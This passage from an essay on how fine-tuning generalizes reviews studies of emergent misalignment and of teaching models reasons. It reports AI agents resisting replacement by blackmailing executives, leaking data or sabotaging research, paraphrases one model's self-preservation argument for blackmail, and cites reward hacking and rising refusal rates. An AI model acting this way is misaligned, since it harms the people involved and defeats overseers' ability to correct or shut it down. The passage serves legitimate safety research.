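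The broad rule may also be simpler. A model that changes its answers only on economics has to separate economics from everything else, much as quus has to separate small numbers from large ones. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already has ways of answering other questions, and leaving those alone might require a smaller change to its weights. We need an experiment to find out which consideration matters more.

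### Economics and music

Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital harm investment, and the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated wealth is at the top. The instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The answers are dry and defensible, and they passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. Another pair of datasets contained answers to 100 casual questions about music, with a preference for country in one and for hip-hop, pop and indie in the other. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on each dataset.

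To measure what they call breadth, they put questions from ten other categories, such as criminal justice, health and relationships, to the model before and after fine-tuning. A judge, also GPT-4.1, scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Training on right-leaning economics shifted answers by an average of −0.20, and training on left-leaning economics shifted them by +0.20. Answers in all ten categories moved in the expected direction both times. Answers about everyday matters such as food and vacations moved too, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Scoring with judge models from other families gave nearly the same pattern. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the training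 had not simply damaged the models. Graham and colleagues call the effect ideological generalization.

The music answers had effects even further from their subject. Germany's official Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire compares a voter's views on 38 policy statements with the positions of the parties. GPT-4.1's answers originally matched the Greens best, at 86%, and the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, at only 24%. After fine-tuning on 100 answers from a country music fan, its match with the AfD rose to 89%. However, the fan's answers contained more than musical taste. One recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which hints at moral views.

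Some of the generalization seems to depend on words more than opinions. The researchers asked the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or whether to stir clockwise. The original model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics. It is hard to see how a consistent political character would explain these changes.

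### Balanced answers as a control

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views and 85 designed to draw out hard-left ones. The judge scored how extreme each response was, from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuning data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
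| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The slant of the answers can't account for the rise from 0.09 to 0.28 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics, so the rise doesn't show that the model took on a right-wing ideology. Balanced answers to the same questions raised the score just as much, and the right-leaning model became at least as extreme on hard-left prompts. Fine-tuning on economics of any kind may make the model more willing to go along with a leading question. Graham and colleagues also suggest that "balanced" economics is itself to the right of GPT-4.1's usual answers.

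The slant of the training data matters more on the other measures. Fine-tuning on balanced economics data shifted the average lean by −0.05, a quarter of the shift from right-leaning economics data. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, the original chose the left-leaning one 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning economics, 59% after balanced and 86% after left-leaning. For extreme views, music provides better evidence, because the two music datasets answer the same 100 questions, but the models trained on them scored 0.65 and 0.28 on the hard-right prompts.

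### Five examples in a prompt

A model can also pick up a slant from examples in its prompt. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They use "amplification" to mean the gap between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from prompting.

On new economics questions, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was small. Right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21 in a prompt and −0.26 through fine-tuning. On the ten other categories, left-leaning examples produced a shift of about +0.15 in a prompt and about +0.21 through fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples in a prompt had almost no overall effect on those categories, but fine-tuning on the same kind of answer shifted responses to the right in every category.

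Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an easy way to preview which direction fine-tuning will move a model. That worked for left-leaning economics, but their figures give little evidence that it worked for right-leaning economics. It also failed for a dataset of snobbish answers about classical music. Five of these answers in a prompt moved the model to the left in all ten categories, while fine-tuning on the whole set moved it slightly to the right on average. The two methods also used different numbers of examples, five in the prompt and up to 200 in the fine-tuning data, so part of the amplification may come from the additional examples.

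### A second model, and ordinary data

The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Its average lean shifted by −0.04 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers, +0.09 after left-leaning ones and −0.06 after balanced ones, so on this measure balanced answers moved Gemma further to the right than right-leaning answers did. The forced choices followed the expected order. Gemma originally chose the left-leaning answer 39% of the time, and this changed to 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced and 46% after left-leaning. The replication confirms that fine-tuning on economics affects Gemma's answers on other subjects, but whether they shift in the direction of the training answers' slant depends on the measure.

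A common remedy for unwanted side effects is to mix ordinary data into the fine-tuning set. Graham and colleagues added 200 everyday questions with GPT-4.1's own answers to the 200 economics examples. The leftward shift fell by half, to +0.10, but remained statistically significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift nearly disappeared, at −0.02, and remained significant in only two. The researchers think the two shifts responded differently because GPT-4.1 already leans left.

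The added questions were about programming, productivity and how to do things, with no political content. A free-market economist and GPT-4.1 might explain how to format a spreadsheet in the same way, so these examples fit the broad rule as well as the narrow one. To exclude the broad rule, the training data would need ordinary answers to questions where the two rules lead to different answers, such as questions about prisons. Researchers did something similar in CoinRun by moving the coin during training, but Graham and colleagues did not test this approach.

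### Sports teams

The cultural associations of training data don't always predict how fine-tuning will change a model, though the results with music might suggest that they do. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to name teams from the American South as its favorites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry wrongly predicted that the first copy would become more conservative and the second more liberal.

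Both copies' answers to nine political questions chosen in advance differed noticeably from the original model's but mostly resembled each other's. Both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion, for instance. Terry suggests they may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or become less coherent. The data may also have been too limited, since each of the roughly 100 examples asked the same question and gave only the name of a team, whereas the music answers in the other study came with reasons and attitudes.

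### Good behavior learned from health conversations

Sometimes developers want the model to learn the broad rule. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI post by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), tested whether rewarding good behavior on some subjects improves it on others. The full paper draws on the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them. If that is right, rewarding honesty in conversations about medicine could strengthen an honest character, which would also affect how the model writes code.

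The team generated realistic conversations in which it is hard to behave well, each aimed at a trait such as truthfulness, openness to correction or fairness. In one, a user about to publish an article asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier really exists. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing, but only on standard data.

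The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to earn a reward without doing the task). Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average gain of 9.1 percentage points in the full paper. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

Two further experiments tested how widely the model applied what it learned. In one, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health and scored an average of 11.3 points higher across all 19. For example, it scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.14. In the other, the team left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

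The subjects of the conversations don't explain these gains. The model improved on seven of ten evaluations when the team rewarded the traits, but it did not improve significantly on any of them when the team used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead.

The training also had a broader effect than the team wanted, making the model refuse more often. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Greater caution can raise scores on some safety tests, but it doesn't fully explain the model's better results. On questions that both models answered, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

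The good behavior was also harder to undo with a prompt. When the models were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the other model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally.

These results are good evidence that rewards in one field can improve behavior in another, but weaker evidence for a single good character. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. The researchers also acknowledge that some evaluations may measure much the same behavior as the traits, even when the subject is different. For example, a model that has learned to admit uncertainty about a drug trial doesn't have to generalize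 very far to admit that its code doesn't work.

### How the form of the data affects scope

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers about one subject can make it behave harmfully on many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Several studies from 2026 find that how far this spreads depends only partly on the content of the examples.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training examples but kept their content. In one dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it admits to a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on odd tastes like this can also cause emergent misalignment. In the reformatted version, the user asks for a computer function that returns the assistant's favorite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. Format changes like this reduced emergent misalignment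 by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues explain this by how similar the training examples are to the test questions. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the starting model's internal activity on 822 user prompts and measured how far each was from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever layer of the network gave the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern. When they instead used a prompt to make a model play a character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were.

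They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil persona. Their evidence counts against a complete change of character, but a model could still adopt a character more fully on some subjects than on others. Either way, a model can apply what it learned to economics only, to everything, or to some range of subjects in between. How widely it does so depends on which prompts are similar by its own measure, which is a counterpart to Quine's inborn sense of resemblance.

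Tone can also matter. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their right-leaning economics answers to sound like a friendly chatbot but kept the same arguments, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety written in the style of a wellness magazine. Its score for challenging users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Fine-tuning on plain scientific answers to the same questions instead raised the score to 0.82.

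Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how easily a surface feature can mislead researchers. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to correct the model's misbehavior, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones, a difference the researchers had initially overlooked. After they matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misbehave again.

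### Predicting scope in advance

The starting model also makes a large difference. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relation to model size. Some of this range may have other causes, since the fine-tuning method changed fewer parts of the lowest-scoring model, and the highest-scoring model also lost some general ability.

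Models with the same overall score can differ in what they have learned. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers equally often to a standard set of eight questions. In a typical pair, the two models differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviors, most often deception.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how harmless a fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. They also tried different learning rates, but none produced a model that fitted risky financial advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This agrees with an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful on one subject. It suggests that the broad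 rule is often the simpler one for the network.

Fine-tuning on good data can also have side effects, though it does not always. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but both caused some. Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift after fine-tuning on sound answers.

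The bank therefore cannot tell how widely its training will apply just by reading its 200 answers. It could fine-tune a second copy of the model on neutral answers to the same questions, with the same length and tone. The difference between the two copies would show the effect of the slant, and the difference between the neutral copy and the original model would show the effect of fine-tuning itself. Previews based on prompts or internal activity might suggest where to look, although so far they are only partly reliable. All these checks depend on someone choosing the test questions. Graham and colleagues picked their categories by hand and acknowledge that their method cannot detect a shift on a subject they did not think to include.

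## Does teaching a model the reasons for its examples settle what it learns?

Human teachers seldom rely on examples alone. A pharmacist training a new colleague would explain that the shop refers questions about doses because the right dose depends on a customer's age, weight and other medicines. A colleague who understands this can tell a customer what ibuprofen is for, even if nobody showed her such a case. In 2026 several research groups tested whether reasons help language models in the same way. Most of them midtrained a model on documents about how it should behave, and why, before fine-tuning it on examples.

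### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) began with examples that fit several values. In these chat transcripts, an assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might like affordable things in general, or American things, or just those cheeses.

The researchers wrote two model specifications, each with a different explanation for the tastes. In the first, the tastes came from a preference for things that are affordable and easy to get. In the second, they came from a preference for things associated with American culture. The researchers generated a varied set of documents from each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

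Afterwards the copies differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

This doesn't yet show that the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese transcripts, because a model trained on many documents praising affordability might prefer cheap things whatever examples come next. Li and colleagues therefore trained control copies on the documents and on general chat data with no cheese preferences. These copies showed the intended value less strongly than the models also trained on the cheese transcripts, which suggests that the documents and transcripts together produced the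 stronger effect.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured this joint effect by subtraction:

joint effect = (documents and cheese − documents only) − (cheese only − neither)

Each term measures how strongly a model's answers express the value. The first bracket is how much the cheese transcripts add for a model already trained on the explanation, and the second is how much they add for a model that wasn't. If the explanation changes what a model learns from the transcripts, the result should be positive.

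| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

The six figures above 0.06 are statistically significant, Gemma's +0.043 is borderline, and the other five could be due to chance. Even a positive figure doesn't always mean the cheese transcripts strengthened the value. In OLMo, the transcripts weakened pro-American answers, but less when the model had trained on the documents first.

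Baines and colleagues call the joint effect small and inconsistent. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues trained theirs with four random seeds. So the cheese experiment still shows that an explanation can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer with a different model could not rely on that effect.

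### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In a test that other researchers devised in 2025, a model runs a company's email and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with a single reply, so the test was out-of-distribution in several ways. The model has to use tools, it comes across the opportunity to do harm by itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement.

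The specification for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge of its situation should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The table shows how often two Qwen models misbehaved. The figures in parentheses come from Baines and colleagues, who tested the released models again.

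| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The advantage over reasoned examples is very large on Qwen2.5 but much smaller on Qwen3, where it shrinks to about three percentage points in the second set of measurements.

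Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The midtrained models did better at every number of examples. With midtraining, Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples to reach a given level if the examples contained no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer if they did. But with the largest sets of reasoned examples, Qwen3 hardly ever misbehaved, whether or not it had trained on the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining may add little to extensive reasoning training, though a harder test might reveal a difference.

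Adding examples that fit two rules equally well cannot favor either rule, so the large sets must have contained something that the small ones lacked or had too little of. This was plausibly the reasoning written into the examples, because it sets out the same principles as the documents. That would explain why the documents reduced the data needed by so much more when the examples had no reasoning. If so, documents and reasoned examples are two ways of giving a model reasons, and using documents requires far fewer examples.

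### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Developers who write a specification have to decide how much to explain. Some argue that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention. Critics reply that values are vague, and that a longer list of explicit rules leaves less room for error. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement explains some of the differences between Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on judgment, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which relies more on rules.

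To compare the two approaches, they wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules and what each required. The second added the reasons and values behind them. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They generated the same amount of training data from each specification and trained the Qwen models on it.

Reasons and subrules both reduced misbehavior in the replacement test compared with the bare rules. The difference was clearer in the models' reasoning, where models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful act. For example, a model with a rule about protecting customers might decide that protecting them required leaking the company's plans.

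| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is some of the best evidence that reasons affect how a model interprets a rule. A subrule gives the answer for one more kind of case, but a model can reinterpret the subrule too, in a way that excuses a violation. A reason makes many excuses implausible at once, because most of them would defeat the rule's purpose. However, the experiment covers only five rules and one family of tests. Subrules might work as well as reasons when the cases are easy to list in advance, as with a tax form.

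### The same good actions, differently explained

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes related experiments at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a group of scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not misbehaved. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the original scenarios.

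They then generated new responses with additional instructions. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit its uncertainty, and follow established rules while arguing openly against any it found unjust. They removed these instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every example, but it now tended to discuss its ethical reasons in its visible answer. Fine-tuning on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%. The pattern was similar when they limited each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

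Underdetermination is a possible explanation. Without the instructions, the model was more likely to ignore the temptation and carry on with its work. That response fits the rule "don't sabotage anyone", but it also fits "keep to the assigned task", which doesn't rule out sabotage that would help with the task. A response that explains why sabotage would be wrong fits the second rule much less well.

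Teaching reasons also worked when the training examples looked very different from the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no stake of its own. Three million tokens of this reduced misbehavior to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to match Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehavior stayed at 19%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the dilemmas themselves.

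The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of the model's behavior, where the scenarios resembling the test made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like these before its release and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

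Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs that behave well, in which a narrator describes how the character reaches its decisions. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior.

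Changes other than adding reasons also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to ordinary chat exercises for reinforcement learning, and made the accompanying instructions more varied. This alone produced a small but significant improvement on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios. The researchers also don't know which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

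### Knowing the reasons and acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered somewhat differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a set of principles as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting them in its own answers.

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind met a similar problem in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash. They generated two kinds of data from a short list of traits they wanted the model to have. The first was documents, such as blog posts, emails and research papers, from a world in which Gemini already has the traits. The second was single-turn conversations, mostly about difficult advice, in which the assistant displays the traits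 without naming them.

Their four main tests differed from this training in other ways. In one, the model acts as a therapist while another model plays a patient who pushes it to confirm a delusion. In another, an automated auditor has five turns to get the model to violate a particular trait, and changes its strategy as it goes. In the other two, the model uses tools while facing pressure to break a constraint or a threat to its autonomy. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved all four results, mildly in some cases and significantly in others. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

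Early midtrained versions of Gemini could list the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from midtraining. They think it helped to plan each document around what the trait was, how Gemini would show it, and why that behavior was an example of it. They also suspect that a list of traits should explain how to weigh one against another and when not to follow them. They did not test either idea separately.

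The team's failures show that a model can learn the wrong behavior even when it has a written account of a trait. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, they trained it on conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was sensible, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Nearly all the examples had the form "if the request is unclear, ask", so a model could fit them by always asking. We would expect this kind of error from simplicity bias.

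The trained model also picked up incidental habits from the synthetic answers, and a document about good character would not specify whether to copy them. Many of those answers opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise, and the model did so 52% of the time. After the team removed answers with that pattern and retrained the model, the rate fell to 41%, and the model confirmed delusions about as often as before.

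Researchers at Oxford and at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, tested a dataset based on Anthropic's constitution. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes how they added the dataset late in pretraining and tested the models at three points: right after midtraining, after fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and after further fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. The models did better than a control model on a few measures, including safety questions unlike those in training, and were less likely to blackmail. Some of the advantages faded when the models were under pressure or had to deal with conflicting values.

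They also found that including constitutional content mattered more than how it was structured. This is reassuring for developers who are unsure how to arrange their documents, but it makes it harder to tell why the content helps. If a model benefits from constitutional material in almost any arrangement, some of the benefit may come from frequent exposure to good values, and less of it from the link between a particular reason and a particular rule.

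### Stories about other AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported much less encouraging results. The study used three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, another on as many documents about AIs that choose a bad one, and the third on neither set. Each set came to about 340 million tokens, eight times as much as Li and colleagues used in the replacement test. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

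On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. On more realistic chat tests, stories about AIs behaving well and stories about AIs behaving badly mostly had similar effects. Both models trained on stories did at least as well as the model trained without them, and the model trained on stories of bad behavior did best on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that stories of either kind may make alignment more prominent to a model.

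The documents were invented news articles, papers, lectures and film plots, each about an AI's choice in a particular situation. They included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative, so a complete lack of reasons can't explain the result. But unlike a specification with reasons, they did not present a set of principles as the model's own or explain how those principles fit together. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's specification among the options it had not yet tried.

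The training that followed also differed. In the replacement test, the documents worked well only when combined with examples of the behavior they explained, and OpenAI's models received no such examples. Anthropic's stories helped without such examples, but the researchers had generated the stories to match Claude's constitution. To test whether the benefits last, Anthropic also used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The studies suggest that a model needs later training that reinforces acting on the reasons.

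### When the examples disagree with the documents

Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training favors a different rule from the one a model was taught first. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a procedure that ranks crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year. Others trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments. Some of these were ambiguous because the crew ranked first by the charter was also the cheapest.

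The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, followed the rule from its documents when the two rules disagreed.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favor the other rule | 13% | 46% |

The documents had a strong effect when the examples gave no guidance, but 164 contrary examples undid much of it. The model that had largely stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

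Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but to some extent the model was learning what the examples taught. Once 2% of the assignments go to the cheapest crew in violation of the charter, "choose the cheapest" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" fails on 164. Whether the model's switch is a failure depends on whether those 164 examples were mistakes, and the model had no information about that.

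A similar experiment on the replacement test avoids this problem. The team replaced 2% of the good answers in the fine-tuning data with answers that violated the specification. No simple alternative rule fit this mixture, because 98% of the examples still supported the specification. Even so, misbehavior in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, it rose from 44% to 65%. The documents still helped, but they did not lead the model to treat a few bad examples as errors. When bad answers made up 20% of the data, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as the original model had before any of this training.

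The team also checked whether models apply rules that appear in the documents but not in the examples. Two of the charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew were missing from the fine-tuning data. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% for a control model. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses in general terms without showing anyone apply them.

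This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace examples with a description of good behavior. It is weaker evidence about reasons, because the charter contains hardly any. Its clerks aim to apply it exactly, but that aim doesn't imply that a tie should go to the crew with the lower registry number. Nobody could guess a missing clause from the rest of the charter, whereas someone who knows that a friend cares about affordability can guess what she thinks of taxis.

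Fine-tuning on examples that leave out a rule can even make a model apply that rule less often. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about it. The model then applied four of the language's rules 75% of the time when a problem called for them. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples that never used those four, it applied them 50% of the time. A learner that treats the choice of examples as evidence might do the same, because a feature that never appears in a thousand examples looks like one that programmers avoid.

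The method of fine-tuning matters too. On a version of Gemma 4, reinforcement learning without written reasoning nearly removed the advantage of the charter documents, and the model came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from a single training run on an invented task, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

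But the companies don't regard the problem as solved. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* had reported that training on principles could carry over to very different situations. Both can be true, because training that improves behavior on several unfamiliar tests may still have no effect in many other situations.

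### Do reasons narrow the choice?

A reason is another finite piece of text, so it can't logically exclude every unintended rule. Suppose a model has learned to prefer cream cheese to Brie because it values affordability, and a user asks it to choose between a $40 pair of boots that lasts a year and a $200 pair that lasts ten. The first pair has a lower price, but the second costs half as much per year. Both readings of "affordable" fit all the cheese transcripts, and the documents giving the reason may never have mentioned durability.

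But these two readings agree about most purchases, and both rule out buying the boots because they are American. The cheese transcripts alone fit rules that have almost nothing in common, but the rules that also fit the reason differ mainly in unusual or borderline cases. So reasons do narrow the choice, provided the model understands a word like "affordable" roughly as people do. It can learn this from its pretraining text, which contains far more uses of the word than any developer could put in a fine-tuning set.

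A model can also go wrong by giving a reason more weight than the people who wrote it intended. In one scenario from *Teaching Claude Why*, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an executive plans to shut it down. In a typical response before the additional training, the model argued that it could no longer serve those interests after a shutdown, and concluded that it should blackmail the executive. It applied its goal consistently, but nobody who wrote that goal meant it to override everything else. After training on the advice dataset, the model considered the same argument and rejected it, on the grounds that a goal doesn't justify every means of pursuing it.

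That training worked by giving the model further reasons, about how much weight a goal should carry. The experiments suggest that this helps more often than not, at least when the examples support the reasons. But the model has to interpret these reasons too, and in some cases it is unclear how they apply. If the pharmacy's assistant has learned that doses depend on a customer's other medicines, it will have to decide whether that covers a customer who asks how much coffee she can drink with her tablets.

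## Can a written rule settle how it is to be applied?

When a specification leaves a case unclear, its writers can add an explanation, but someone has to apply that text too. In sections 198 to 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that such explanations cannot by themselves settle what a rule requires.

### "Do not give medical advice"

Suppose the pharmacy's owner puts a single instruction in her assistant's prompt: "Do not give medical advice." A customer asks what ibuprofen is for. The answer could count as advice or as information, so the owner adds a definition of "medical advice." More questions come in, and she adds a clarification for each.

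| Clarification | Case it settles | Case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice means recommending what a particular person should do about their health. | Saying what ibuprofen is for (allowed) | Saying how many tablets most adults take |
| A statement is a recommendation if a customer would naturally act on it. | Saying how many tablets most adults take (forbidden) | Reading out the dose on the leaflet |
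| Reading out the leaflet is not a recommendation. | Reading out the dose (allowed) | Choosing between the adult's and the child's dose for a boy of 13 |
| Do not use facts about the customer to choose what to read out. | Choosing a dose for the boy (forbidden) | Reading out the part about pregnancy to a customer who asks for it |

Each clarification settles one case, but its wording leaves another unclear. The first also forbids a reply the owner would want to allow. If a customer reports crushing chest pain, "call an ambulance" recommends what a particular person should do about his health, so her definition rules it out. She can make an exception for emergencies, but then she may have to explain what an emergency is.

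A conscientious employee might have any of these doubts, and enough clarifications may resolve them for the whole staff. But the clarifications would not satisfy Kripke's skeptic, who could suggest that "recommend" means recommending something to any customer except the ten-thousandth. If the owner replies that she meant all customers, he can reinterpret "all" in a similar way. As Wittgenstein wrote, an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

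Wright (2012) separates the question of how I can tell which rule I used to follow from the question of how I can tell what the rule I grasp requires of me here. Kripke connects this regress with the first question, but Wright thinks it belongs with the second. The pharmacy's ordinary difficulties fit Wright's view, since everyone knows which instruction is in the prompt and the doubt is about what it requires.

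### Carroll's tortoise

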